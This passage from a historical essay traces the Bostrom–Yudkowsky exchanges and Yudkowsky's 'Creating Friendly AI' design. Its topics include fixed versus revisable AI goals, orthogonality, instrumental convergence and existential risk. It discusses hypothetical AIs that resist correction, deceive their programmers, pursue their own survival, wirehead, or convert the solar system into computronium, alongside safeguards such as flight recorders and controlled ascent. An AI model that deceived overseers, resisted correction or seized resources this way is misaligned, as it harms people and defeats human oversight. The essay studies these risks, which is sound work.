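He gave a 1% chance that imposed values could lead to paradise where the alternative was extermination. But people would also have to forbid enhancing human intelligence, or impose the same values on themselves, and he thought lasting success at that was a hundred times less likely. He didn't explain how he arrived at either figure.

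On 7 December Bostrom (1998) described his proposal as two tasks. The first was to define a moral system that greatly values humans' survival and their gradual change into posthumans. The second was to give the superintelligence "a strong desire to live by this moral system". He thought the system would not need to cover every case, because a superintelligence could work out how people meant it to apply.

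When asked what would happen if they got it wrong, Bostrom answered, "Then possibly we're fucked." But he thought the endless screaming unlikely, and he proposed safeguards, such as a clause that would let humans or their descendants overrule the other laws by democratic decision. Yudkowsky had compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop. Bostrom wanted to climb aboard before it picked up speed and get into the driver's seat. He said he hoped to write a paper over the Christmas holiday on how to control a superintelligence.

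The democratic clause helps with mistakes that people notice and can vote on. It does little about an AI that influences how they vote, like the persuasive machine Bostrom imagined in 1996. The clause also needs a definition of who counts as a human descendant.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply about whether to protect humans. Bostrom wanted to make sure that superintelligences would be kind to humans and let them upload, whether or not this was moral. Yudkowsky replied that guaranteeing this would itself be immoral. He compared it to torturing children to death, and said he was much surer that it was evil. Bostrom answered that nobody should ask people to engineer their own martyrdom, and that there were enough resources in the universe to be generous. He also recommended sparing humans as a "moral insurance policy", in case human life turned out to have great moral value.

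The insurance argument is the best in the exchange, because it uses Yudkowsky's own premise against him. If nobody knows the objective morality, nobody can be so certain that protecting humans is evil. Wrongly destroying humans would also be a much worse mistake than wrongly sparing them, since a superintelligence could reconsider sparing them later but couldn't easily bring them back.

### "Posthuman mind control", February and March 1999

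The dispute resumed in February 1999 in a discussion of additions to a list of frequently asked questions. The question was whether giving posthumans built-in values would amount to controlling their minds. Bostrom thought posthumans would not experience it as control. In words Yudkowsky quoted on 23 February, Bostrom said that a being with a certain fundamental value "*doesn't want to change it*, per definition". He argued that it would no more look for a way around the value than Yudkowsky was trying to abolish his own survival instinct.

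Yudkowsky replied that he was indeed trying to abolish the instinct. Evolution had produced it for reasons other than morality, he argued, so it was unlikely to match what was right. He also asked Bostrom to agree to leave out any safeguards against changing the initial goals, since by Bostrom's theory they would make no difference. This was a fair challenge, but the theory covers only deliberate changes, so safeguards could still be useful against accidental ones.

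Bostrom offered a compromise, which Yudkowsky quoted the next day. Programmers would give superintelligences respect for human rights as a fundamental value, but leave them free to think about morality and to change their own motivation once they were intelligent enough. If there was an objective morality, they could discover and adopt it. Yudkowsky said he would be happy with this outcome of the debate, though he still worried that an AI with both initial and Interim goals might go insane if the two conflicted.

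Bostrom had conceded less than it appears, because by his definition an AI for which human rights are fundamental doesn't want to give them up. It would exchange them for the objective morality only if it also had a stronger desire to be objectively moral.

On 25 February Bostrom attacked the Interim goal system. He argued that if we know nothing about objective values, then for all we know it is horribly bad for anyone to look for them. His objection reveals a gap in the last step of Yudkowsky's derivation. In December Yudkowsky had told Dubrovsky that it would be "unqualifiedly good" for a superintelligence to find out whether life is good or bad and act on the answer, because this would serve the correct value either way. That conclusion assumes that the search does no serious harm in itself and that the superintelligence acts on what it finds. Bostrom had questioned both assumptions.

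Bostrom added that being rational means maximising expected utility according to one's *present* preferences. A person who would rather play the video game Duke Nukem than look for objective values is not being irrational, provided they have considered the long-term consequences.

That evening Yudkowsky tried to make his case without objective morality. He said he could write an AI that ran without initial goals, because a system that can reason about its own reasoning and learn from experience can also make choices. He thought superintelligences "probably don't have goal systems, period". He saw a goal system as one rather centralised way of connecting choices to a mind, and as an accident of how human brains work. He argued that choices depend on knowledge and would therefore change as intelligence grew, so a perfectly constant goal system was "a chimera".

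In *Comparative AI disasters*, Yudkowsky (1999) told the list that he had realised only that day that his own design did not need a goal system, and that he had been "flat wrong" to expect an AI to keep one well into superintelligence. He now saw goals as a way to store the results of reasoning so that the AI does not have to repeat that reasoning for every choice.

He illustrated the danger with two AIs that are identical except for their goals. "Bostrom's AI" has an initial goal to maximise joy, without a justification. "Yudkowsky's AI" pursues joy because it has reasoned that pleasure is probably good. At first they make the same choices. Then each finds that its goal system is inefficient and replaces it. Yudkowsky's AI can carry its goal over to the new system, because the reasons for the goal are spread throughout its knowledge. Bostrom's AI may take its unexplained goal for an artefact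 of the old system and discard it, and then "Lord knows" what it will do. He acknowledged that if either man did his job properly, the AI would ask for advice before changing its goals.

This is Yudkowsky's strongest argument in the exchange, because it shows how an AI could lose its values without deciding that they are wrong. But it only partly supports his conclusion. It gives a reason to explain goals to an AI instead of merely inserting them, but no reason to expect an AI that has lost its goals to find moral ones.

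On 27 February Bostrom answered the claim that an AI can do without goals. He wrote that intelligent behaviour means "smart, purposeful action", so anything that behaves intelligently has goals by definition, though it doesn't need emotions. A shrewd military commander can do his job without feeling anything, but he has to know what outcome he is trying to bring about.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom were partly using the same word for different things. Yudkowsky meant a separate part of the program that stores goals, and Bostrom meant whatever outcome the system's behaviour is directed at. A program's behaviour can be directed at an outcome without such a part, as a person can be ambitious without keeping a list of ambitions. Bostrom's sense is the relevant one for predicting whether a superintelligence will kill people. But his definition doesn't show that the outcome an AI aims at will stay the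 same when it redesigns itself.

### Can fundamental values change rationally?

Whether a superintelligence would be moral became the main question in the last week of the exchange. On 28 February Bostrom told another member, Billy Brown, that people use their more fundamental values to decide how to change their less fundamental ones. He said that fundamental values can also change, but that people don't change them deliberately except in what he called the mind-scan situation. Brown worried that a set of moral principles doesn't determine what an AI will decide. Bostrom thought this problem would be easier to solve for a superintelligence than for a human-level AI, because people could make the superintelligence want to interpret its values as its creators had intended.

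Yudkowsky replied that people switch fundamental values "all the time", for instance when they change religion. His own had gone from eating, sleeping and surviving to serving humanity, then to bringing about the Singularity, and finally to doing "what is right".

On 1 March Bostrom gave three answers. Values may change without a rational choice, as at puberty. People may also be wrong about which of their values are fundamental, since few would suffer torment and death for the ones they profess. And someone who finds that two supposedly fundamental values conflict has to decide how much weight to give each, which shows that neither was truly fundamental. He added that "do what is right" sounded almost like "do what is the best thing to do", which has no content.

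The next day, Yudkowsky asked whether fundamental values were then just the values that don't change. He also said his own was not empty, because he would stop working towards the Singularity if he came to think it was wrong. This shows that the goal affects his behaviour. But he already had beliefs about what is right, whereas a machine with only the instruction "do what is right" would need something to determine what those words refer to.

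Bostrom answered on 3 March with an imaginary robot called RatioBot, which exists on a computer screen and has two parts. One is a long list of possible states of its world, each with a number for its value. The other simulates every sequence of ten moves and picks the sequence that leads to the highest-valued state it can reach. A slightly smarter version plans further ahead and sets itself subgoals. It can revise the subgoals when it finds better ones, but it has no reason to revise the list, which contains its fundamental values.

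Yudkowsky objected that humans don't work that way. He said they have innate desires, which don't change, and purposes, which are beliefs and can be true or false like any others. If he thinks his purpose ought to be something else, he said, it changes. He asked whether Bostrom's fundamental values, which included long, healthy and blissful lives for as many people as possible, were *true* in Bostrom's view. He also asked what Bostrom would do if a Power told him that all Powers shared those values except for "blissful".

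On 4 March Bostrom agreed that RatioBot was not a model of the human mind. He said he did not understand what it would mean for his values to be true. If the Power appeared, he might conclude that he had described what he wanted incorrectly, since it is hard to say exactly what one wants.

That is reasonable to say about a person, but it makes his thesis hard to refute, because any apparent change in someone's fundamental values can count as irrational or as the discovery that they had misunderstood themselves. The thesis is clearest for RatioBot, whose values are listed, and much less clear for a mind whose values nobody has written down.

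They also discussed who might build a dangerous AI. Bostrom feared that selection would favour AIs with selfish values, and that these AIs would annihilate humanity and take its resources. Yudkowsky asked who would be dumb enough to create an AI that wanted to survive, reproduce and compete. Bostrom suspected that many people would. Yudkowsky replied that in that case he would have to create his own AI first. He said that he would oppose any attempt to wipe out humanity, but that an entity clever enough to do so without risking a horrible mistake should be able to succeed despite him.

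Yudkowsky still believed that any goals people programmed into an AI would be wrong and that something else would eventually replace them. Bostrom called this an open question, on which Moravec and others disagreed with Yudkowsky. He thought that careful people could probably avoid mistakes that would lead AIs to exterminate us.

### An AI that knows the rule and ignores it

Suppose that RatioBot gets a third part, a complete and accurate account of morality, which it can use to answer any question about right and wrong. Its list still gives the highest values to states in which it has collected the most coins, and it can get more coins by crushing another robot, which can feel pain. If asked whether this would be wrong, RatioBot correctly answers yes. It then crushes the other robot, because the part that picks its moves uses only the list.

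Yudkowsky could reply that a belief about what one ought to do changes one's purposes. But nothing in RatioBot connects the account of morality to the choice of moves, and he said explicitly that he was describing humans, not how an AI must be. He could also reply that a more intelligent RatioBot would notice that its list has no justification and replace it. But RatioBot would deliberately replace the list only if it preferred the results of doing so. It compares results using its current list, and by that measure replacing the list is worse because it would lead to fewer coins.

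So greater intelligence doesn't make RatioBot moral. It would become moral if somebody connected its beliefs about right and wrong to its choices, and that connection is very close to the moral drive Bostrom wanted to build in. Yudkowsky's own AI would also need such a connection, or it could discover the objective morality without acting on it. But his design, unlike Bostrom's, left open what morality requires. By September 2000 Yudkowsky himself wanted to give an AI default goals in case there turned out to be no "meaning of life".

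The example weakens Bostrom's remedy more than his diagnosis. He relied on a superintelligence to understand what people mean by their moral terms, but the programmers must give it the desire to act on that understanding before it is superintelligent, when it may still misunderstand those terms. If they write the wrong list, RatioBot has no more reason to correct it than to abandon a good one. The stability Bostrom counted on to preserve good values would also preserve bad ones, so his safeguards would have to be right the first time.

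### The orthogonality thesis

One could object that RatioBot doesn't really understand morality, because anyone who fully understood that an act was wrong would have some motive not to do it. Bostrom had no answer to this in 1998, but *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gives one. Even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, an agent might lack whatever faculty such understanding requires and still be extremely good at getting what it wants. A RatioBot that gives the right answers about morality without fully understanding them is therefore just as dangerous to the other robot.

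Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He allows for exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold very complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom's claim of December 1998, that a superintelligence could be immoral, is a special case of the orthogonality thesis. If almost any goal is compatible with superintelligence, then so are immoral ones. But the claim does not imply the thesis, because there could be wicked superintelligences even if many other goals were impossible for them. Bostrom's evidence in 1998 was also too narrow for the general thesis. He pointed to humans who were both intelligent and wicked, but all human minds are similar compared with the range of possible minds, as he stresses in 2012. An AI's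 only goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

The paper also defines intelligence more carefully, as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, whether or not the ends are reasonable. Bostrom had come close to this definition in February 1999 with "smart, purposeful action" and his remarks about Duke Nukem, but his December posts contain no such definition. Without one, somebody could defend Yudkowsky by counting moral behaviour as part of intelligence.

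In 1998 Bostrom separated recognising good from being motivated to do it, but did not develop the distinction. In 2012 he connected it with David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate action without some desire. He then argued that the thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have desires strong enough to override them, or might become very intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. It might also be so alien that it has nothing we would call beliefs or desires.

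His argument about stable values changed too. In 1999 he said that a being doesn't want to change its fundamental values *by definition*. In 2012 he argued that an agent usually has a practical reason to keep its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. The later argument is better because it explains why the goals would be stable and allows for exceptions. For example, an agent whose goals others can read may gain their trust by changing them, which may be what he meant by the mind-scan situation.

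Bostrom adds in a note that the thesis doesn't mean it is easy to give an AI a chosen goal. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a later paper that defends a narrower version of the thesis, also concludes that high intelligence is no reason to presume an AI will be moral, so people have to find out its goals directly.

The most important idea missing from the posts of 1998 and 1999 is what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals will tend to want some of the same things, such as their own survival, because these help with almost any goal. He credits Stephen Omohundro with two pioneering papers on the subject in 2008. Combined with the orthogonality thesis, this idea explains why an AI with a harmless-sounding goal could be dangerous. The dangerous AIs in Bostrom's earlier posts are wicked, malicious or selfish. Yudkowsky's "Singularity Analysis"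 is closer to the later argument, because it describes a superintelligence that is indifferent to humans and kills them to use their atoms.

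## Friendly AI in Yudkowsky's texts of 2001

In March 1999 Yudkowsky still thought that any goals people programmed into an AI would be wrong. In June 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design for an AI whose highest goal comes from its programmers. By then he was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit founded in July 2000.

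In a footnote to the book, Yudkowsky writes that between the ages of five and eighteen he always imagined getting rich first and paying for his projects afterwards, and that he once almost started an internet company. He chose the Institute instead, partly because nineteen out of twenty such companies fail. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the Institute began to accept donations on 8 April 2001, once it had tax-exempt status.

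### From haste to design

In September 2000 Yudkowsky put "Coding a Transhuman AI" aside to write a small companion paper called "Friendly AI". On 18 April 2001 he told the Extropians list, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky 2001), that it was ready for comment. It had taken eight months and had grown into a book of 740 kilobytes, more than twice as long as the rest of "Coding a Transhuman AI". He called it the "open commentary" version, and the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists it as version 0.9. Version 1.0 followed on 15 June.

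The April post includes a full table of contents, with headings for most of the book's main ideas. Yudkowsky used the term "causal rewrite semantics" in April and changed it to "causal validity semantics" by June. The June chapter on "cleanly Friendly" goal systems has no counterpart in the April list. Any idea with its own heading in April dates from 18 April 2001 or earlier, but his June wording of it may be newer.

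In the June text Yudkowsky briefly describes his own past in the third person. His philosophy had been through several unexpected events "sufficient to invalidate entire philosophical systems, right down to the roots", but he had remained altruistic. He gives no dates, but other documents show that he changed his mind about programming goals into an AI between March 1999 and September 2000, no later than about two months after the Singularity Institute was founded. By September 2000 he wanted an AI to have default goals in case life had no meaning. That autumn he gave a talk that touched on Friendly AI at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler chaired.

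Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would handle the collapse of its basic philosophy at least as well as he had handled such collapses. The passage also suggests why, although he doesn't present it as the reason. His own philosophy had collapsed several times, so he had reason to expect to be wrong again, and a superintelligence acting on a mistaken philosophy might leave nobody to correct it.

Yudkowsky's reversal was only partial. He still rejected Asimov's laws, and he still thought that nobody could force goals on an AI that rewrites itself. He wanted the AI to outgrow its makers, so that a "truly perfect" Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. But he no longer expected an AI to find morality from a blank start. It would begin with goals from people and treat what people told it as evidence for improving those goals. This is close to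 the compromise Bostrom had offered him in February 1999.

### Hostility by default

Yudkowsky thought that a rebellion by resentful AIs, which films had taught people to fear, was the wrong thing to worry about. He gave the example of a punch on the nose. A person who is punched hits back almost automatically, but a young AI might conclude only that it should stand somewhere else next time. To invent retaliation, it would have to work out that the blow was deliberate, that the attacker was aiming at "the AI" rather than, for instance, its memory, and that hitting back makes people less likely to hit it again. Humans can skip this reasoning because evolution gave them an instinct to retaliate, and such a complicated mechanism does not appear in a program by itself.

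Yudkowsky said the same about selfishness. Natural selection works mainly on individuals, so evolved creatures have self-centred goals. He described such a goal system as "something that's added to a mind, not something that's taken away". On this view, an unselfish AI has no hidden selfishness that might emerge later.

People often objected that if retaliation is useful, an AI will notice this and give itself the instinct, because instincts are faster. Yudkowsky replied that the instinct would save a computer about a millisecond, but would make it retaliate even when this damaged the goals that retaliation was supposed to serve. Judged by those goals, the instinct would do more harm than good. This is a good reply for an AI with good goals, but it gives no reason to think that an AI with bad goals would be safe.

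In a short section on "convergent subgoals", Yudkowsky explained how an AI with bad goals could kill people without being hostile. Convergent subgoals are aims that help achieve many different goals, and Bostrom later called the tendency to pursue them instrumental convergence. The most obvious is becoming more effective. Another is turning all the matter in the solar system, including human bodies, into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. The AI might gain very little from this, but even a tiny gain is enough reason to do it if its goals give no value to how things are now.

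Yudkowsky published this idea seven years before Omohundro's two papers, and the heading "Convergent subgoals" already appears in the April table of contents. He also saw limits to it. An AI whose goal can be achieved once and for all has no reason to keep existing afterwards. Even an AI with a lasting goal only needs *some* capable mind to share that goal, so the arrival of such a mind from the star Aldebaran would do just as well as the AI's own survival.

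Yudkowsky wrote that convergent subgoals were "not a killer problem for Friendly AI", since an AI that values people won't adopt a subgoal that destroys them. This is true, but safety then depends entirely on getting the AI's final goals right. His argument gives no reason to think an AI would be safe by default, even though it shows that hatred would not arise that way.

### Supergoals and subgoals

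Yudkowsky designed Friendly AI for the worst case. He assumed that the AI would go from human level to superintelligence within weeks or hours, that it would have advanced nanotechnology, and that its makers had to avoid even a single irreversible mistake. The cautious assumption depends on the question being answered. Someone planning a toll bridge should assume few drivers when estimating revenue and many heavy lorries when calculating its strength.

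A supergoal, unlike a subgoal, is wanted for its own sake. Yudkowsky used numbers to show where a subgoal gets its value. If doing A is worth 23.75 and not doing it is worth 8.94, A is better by 14.81. An event that has an 83% chance of leading to A is then worth

0.83 × 14.81 = 12.29

This value comes entirely from A. If A becomes less desirable, or the AI learns that the event doesn't lead to A, the subgoal loses value. An AI that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge on fire. Once it learns that water makes sponges wet and fire doesn't, it will use water, but its supergoal will stay the same.

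In a "cleanly Friendly" system, Friendliness is the only supergoal. The AI seeks to improve itself only because a more capable Friendly AI could do more good. It does not find harmful subgoals desirable, so Friendliness never has to overrule them. Yudkowsky used what he called volition as a working definition of Friendliness. Under this definition, the AI should not cause involuntary pain, death or alteration, should try to prevent them, and should try to fulfil people's requests.

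A young AI often can't see why a subgoal is useful, so the programmers have to tell it. Yudkowsky used Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities from evidence, to show why the AI would believe them. Suppose the AI gives a 10% probability to the claim that curiosity leads to discoveries. It expects the programmers to make this claim 90% of the time if it is true, but only one time in 10,000 if it is false. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, the programmers make the claim correctly in 9,000 and wrongly in 9. When the AI hears the claim, it therefore raises the probability to 9,000/9,009, or 99.9%.

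The AI believes the programmers' claim mainly because it thinks they would hardly ever make it if it were false. Yudkowsky therefore warned them never to exaggerate. If one in five of the statements they label 99% certain is wrong, the AI will learn to read "99%" as 80%.

### Correcting a wrong supergoal

In most designs this method can correct subgoals, because evidence can change the AI's beliefs about what leads to what. The method cannot correct supergoals, which are correct by definition in these designs. Like RatioBot with its list of values, the AI would have no reason to accept a change to them.

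Yudkowsky's solution was "external reference semantics". According to a summary on the research site Alignment Forum, an AI with these semantics treats its supergoals as hypotheses about Friendliness. Friendliness is something outside the AI, and the AI's present supergoals may describe it wrongly or incompletely.

A traffic controller can serve as an example. Yudkowsky mentions one that might start running over pedestrians to speed up traffic, simply because it has never occurred to it that this is bad. The figures below are invented. Suppose the programmers told the AI that Friendliness in traffic means fast journeys, and forgot about people on foot. The AI gives a 90% probability to "only speed matters" and 10% to "speed and pedestrians' safety both matter". It is considering whether to abolish pedestrian crossings, which would be worth 10 units if only speed matters and −50 if safety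 matters too:

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = +4

It therefore plans to abolish them. Then a programmer tells it that pedestrians matter. The AI expects to hear this 90% of the time if it is true, and 1% of the time if it is false. Its new probability that safety matters is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.09/0.099, or about 91%

The AI now values abolishing the crossings at about −45, so it leaves them alone. It accepted the correction because it wants to be Friendly and has learned something about what that involves.

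The AI also has a reason not to silence the programmer beforehand. If it ignores all objections and goes ahead, its expected gain is 4. If it waits and goes ahead only when nobody objects, its expected gain is

0.891 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 8.4

The first number is the probability that only speed matters and nobody objects. The second is the probability that safety matters and the programmer fails to say so. Being open to correction is worth more than twice as much to the AI as being left alone. But an AI for which speed is correct by definition will resist correction, because by its own measure abolishing the crossings is worth 10 and accepting the correction is worth nothing.

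This is the best idea in the book, but it depends on the AI trusting the programmers. If the AI expected them to make the same objection whether or not it was true, hearing it would not change the AI's beliefs. Yudkowsky admitted "an unfortunate circularity", because the programmers tell the AI how reliable they are. He pointed out that the AI can test their reliability, but if it started out convinced that their statements were worthless, their reassurances would not persuade it.

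The AI also becomes less open to correction as it grows more certain. If it gave safety a one-in-a-million chance of mattering, the same objection would raise this only to about one in 11,000, and the AI would remove the crossings. That is harmless if the AI has good grounds for its certainty, but the programmers would most need to correct it when it does not.

### Shapers and causal validity

The traffic controller needs some idea of what its hypotheses about Friendliness refer to. If Friendliness meant whatever the programmers called Friendly, the AI could make anything Friendly by getting them to call it that. Yudkowsky therefore proposed having the AI ask why the programmers believe what they do.

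Yudkowsky called the principles behind people's moral beliefs "shapers". The Alignment Forum summary gives the example of the equality of persons, which itself rests on deeper principles. An AI that has learned these principles can guess how the programmers would answer new questions and catch their mistakes. Suppose a programmer who lives in the northern suburbs tells an AI traffic controller that cars from the north should always go first. The AI can recognize that this conflicts with the principle of equality he taught it, and discount his instruction. Yudkowsky added "anchors" so that the AI could also learn principles that the programmers use unconsciously.

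An AI with "causal validity semantics" examines what caused its goals and whether that cause was a good one. Yudkowsky argued that such an AI would give a line of code no special authority and would treat it only as evidence that a programmer thought the line was a good idea. Writing a craving for ice cream into the code would work only if typing "I think you should have a craving for ice cream" at the keyboard would work equally well.

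The simplest case for teaching this is a programmer correcting his own spelling. Suppose he meant to give pedestrians' safety a weight of 50 but typed 5. The AI can work out that the 5 was a typo, and that a typo is no reason to value safety less. The same reasoning applies to bigger mistakes. If the whole theory of shapers is wrong, the AI can still recover because it knows that the programmers adopted the theory to make it Friendly.

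Finally, the AI judges all its principles by those same principles until the result is stable. Yudkowsky expected the AI to arrive at "normative altruism". He conceded that some circularity might be unavoidable, since the goal system has to meet its own standards.

An AI's approval of its own goals is weak evidence that they are good, since an AI that wanted only paperclips would probably approve of its goals too. The process therefore needs a good starting point. Yudkowsky also hoped that it would lead to a single answer, or at least to similar enough answers. In 1998 he had assumed that morality has unique answers. In 2001 he made finding such answers a goal for the AI, but he still had no proof that two well-made AIs would reach the same ones.

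### Safeguards that need the AI's consent

An AI that can rewrite all its code can remove any restraint it doesn't want. Yudkowsky wrote, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." So he wanted safeguards that the AI would agree to while it was still Friendly, as a precaution against what it might become.

Yudkowsky's main example was a rule never to hide anything from the programmers. A young AI may conclude that it has a good reason to deceive them. But an AI that has gone wrong would probably reach the same conclusion, and it is much more likely that the AI has gone wrong than that deception really is best. So the AI should want its future self to be unable to deceive anyone. It could help to set up a "flight recorder" that copies its thoughts to storage it cannot alter. The recorder would then capture any intention to hide something before the AI could act on it.

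The "controlled ascent" was a safeguard for the moment when the AI becomes able to improve itself very fast. The programmers would ask it to wait until they had caught up with their work on Friendliness. This was a remarkable request from Yudkowsky, who had wanted to reach the Singularity as fast as possible, although the delay was only temporary. A Friendly but immature AI would agree to wait, but one that had already lost its Friendliness would have no reason to. The flight recorder is the better safeguard because it keeps working after the AI has stopped cooperating, provided the AI can't tamper with it.

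### Wireheading

Yudkowsky used "wireheading" for a failure in which an AI starts to value a sign of success instead of success itself. Some critics argued that the AI's real supergoal is whichever piece of code reports "a goal has been achieved", so the AI is bound to end up just triggering the report.

Yudkowsky gave three answers. First, the AI could notice success by thinking about it, without a separate pleasure mechanism. Second, if signs of success always replaced success itself, then signs of those signs should replace them in turn, and so on without end. Third, and most importantly, an AI judges possible futures by its current supergoals. When it imagines a future self in bliss because its goal system has broken down, it sees a future in which nobody is working on its goals, and its reaction, he wrote, is "Uh oh" and not "Oh boy!"

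Bostrom had made much the same point on the list in January 1997, when he proposed giving a self-modifying system a goal outside itself. The last answer is sound for an AI with such a goal, but it doesn't help if the programmers have built an AI to maximise its own reward, because then the sign of success is its goal.

Yudkowsky later took this danger more seriously. In 2001, to show where his opponents' reasoning led, he described a mind "gobbling whole solar systems" to store an ever larger count of its achievements. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), he treated almost the same outcome as a real risk, warning that an AI built around a reward button might fill the solar system with ever larger representations of its total reward.

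### The subgoal stomp and the Riemann Hypothesis

In a "subgoal stomp", an AI pursues a subgoal in a way that destroys the supergoal it was meant to serve. In the standard example, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. To do so, the AI turns the solar system into computronium, killing everyone, including the person who asked.

The Riemann hypothesis scenario comes from Minsky. *Marvin Minsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a message dated 27 February 2001, says that Minsky raised it at the Foresight gathering the previous autumn and that the forthcoming "Friendly AI" would credit him. However, Yudkowsky names nobody in the section of version 1.0 that describes the scenario. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that the idea may have originated with Minsky. Yudkowsky's message is much better evidence, since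 he wrote it within a few months of hearing the talk.

Yudkowsky saw two ways this could happen. In one, the AI values people but doesn't look far enough ahead to notice that its plan will kill them. He suggested simple warning signs, such as the mass of everything the plan would affect, that would prompt the AI to think harder. He also argued that an AI clever enough to convert the solar system would be clever enough to notice the people in it. He expected many small mistakes of this kind to turn up in the laboratory first, so "we won't be blindsided".

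In the other case, the programmers make solving the problem the AI's only supergoal. Yudkowsky attributed this to "sheer gibbering stupidity". The programmers want the proof for a reason, and they don't want it enough to kill six billion people. If they give the AI the goal without the reason, it has no way of knowing this.

Yudkowsky's argument about small mistakes covers only the first case. An AI whose only goal is to prove the Riemann Hypothesis would look well behaved in a laboratory, where it could only work on the proof. Its indifference to people would show only when it became powerful enough to use them as material. Yudkowsky was also too quick to blame stupidity. Programmers can leave out something they care about without noticing, as the imaginary traffic engineers did with pedestrians.

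### Other objections and his replies

Minsky had a more basic objection, according to Yudkowsky. When Yudkowsky tried to answer the Riemann example after Minsky's talk, Minsky interrupted to say that nobody could give a real definition of Friendliness. Yudkowsky said he would get to that in a minute, and Minsky then asked for him to be taken away from the microphone. This report has only Yudkowsky's account of the incident, which he wrote to counter rumours that he had lost his temper.

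Yudkowsky didn't get to reply to Minsky, but the book contains an answer. It distinguishes the content of Friendliness, which is the right decisions, from its structure, which makes an AI want to learn what the right decisions are. Yudkowsky thought that with a good enough structure, programmers might succeed without a formal definition, just by answering the AI's questions about particular cases. This is a fair answer to Minsky, since people also learn what kindness is without a definition. But the structure needs shapers, and choosing the right ones is a large part of defining Friendliness.

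Others thought that selfish AIs would outcompete Friendly ones, as capitalist societies had outperformed communist ones. Yudkowsky replied that markets work well for humans because humans are already selfish. He argued that Friendly AIs could trade and compete wherever that gave the best results, and could also cooperate in ways that selfish AIs could not. He wrote that even if Friendly AIs turned out to be less efficient, a responsible builder should accept the loss.

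Another suggestion was to treat AIs well so that they would treat us well. Yudkowsky agreed that any intelligent AI would cooperate with people who could help or hurt it. But this motive disappears when the AI becomes so powerful that people can do neither. Programmers would have to build in any friendship that lasts after cooperation stops benefiting the AI, and he saw no reason this would be easier than building in unconditional Friendliness. An AI that felt it only owed us something might also "pension us off" with 1% of the galaxy.

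Yudkowsky was less convincing about power. Some critics said that no truly Friendly AI would take control of the world. He answered that people distrust absolute power because humans evolved to abuse it, and an AI need not share this tendency. He described a "Sysop", a superintelligence that would run all the matter in human space like an operating system and make it physically impossible to harm anyone without their consent. But an AI with no desire to abuse power could still have a mistaken idea of harm, and nobody could overrule it.

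### What he gave up

By May 2004 Yudkowsky had replaced his 2001 definition of Friendliness, under which an AI was to fulfil people's requests. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he imagines a man called Fred who asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A doesn't help him, so an AI should go by what he would want if he knew the facts.

Yudkowsky extended this to everybody. The AI should work out what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agree. A strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. In 2001 he had expected most moral questions to come down to what each individual chooses. Now he did not think an AI should grant Fred a dangerous wish, even if Fred had heard the warning and insisted.

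Yudkowsky still thought that defining Friendliness was not the hardest problem, and he still wanted a young AI to call a programmer or shut down when it was too uncertain. But he was much less confident that careful people would get the goals right. He now wrote that the hard part was to find a framework that "doesn't automatically wipe out the human species". In one of his examples, people train an AI to make humans smile, and it ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Such an AI might show no sign of the problem while it was weak, which undermines his earlier assurance that warning signs would appear in the laboratory.

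By 2001 Yudkowsky had also begun to turn against faster computers, which in 1996 he had wanted as a means of reaching the Singularity. According to the Alignment Forum summary, he argued in 2001 that more computing power makes it easier to build an AI without understanding it, but not easier to make one Friendly. In 2004 he wrote that Moore's law was steadily lowering the intelligence a person would need to wipe out the human species.

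## Existential risk in Bostrom's paper of 2001–2002

In April 2001, the same month Yudkowsky released his draft of "Friendly AI", Bostrom gave a talk on threats to humanity's future at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto. He published it as *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which lists superintelligence alongside nuclear war, engineered viruses and asteroids.

According to Oxford University's online repository, the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published Bostrom's *Existential risks* on 1 March 2002, when he was at Yale. The paper's header gives 2001 as the date of the first version. In a note, Bostrom says he wrote the paper's advice on defence budgets before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that American priorities have since moved in the direction he wanted.

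### Scope, intensity and lost potential

Bostrom sorted risks by scope (how many people are in danger) and intensity (how badly each of them would suffer). A risk is terminal if it kills its victims or cripples them permanently, and endurable if they can recover or cope. For a single person, life imprisonment counts as terminal. He gave examples for five boxes of a six-box grid. The sixth box, for risks that are both global and terminal, contains existential risks.

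| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risks |

Bostrom classified even horrible events as endurable if humanity could eventually recover from them, as it could from a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years.

Bostrom added probability as a third dimension, meaning the best estimate people can make with what they know. The first atomic bomb test was therefore an existential risk, since there was some concern that it would ignite the atmosphere. Such an ignition later proved physically impossible, but people have to decide based on what they know at the time.

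An existential disaster either wipes out intelligent life from Earth or, in Bostrom's words, would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He divided such disasters into four classes and took two of the names from T. S. Eliot's lines about how the world ends:

- In a **bang**, intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly. For example, somebody releases tiny self-copying robots that eat the biosphere.
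- In a **crunch**, people survive but can never become posthuman. Civilisation might collapse after it has used up the coal, oil and ores that are easy to reach, so that the survivors can't rebuild it.
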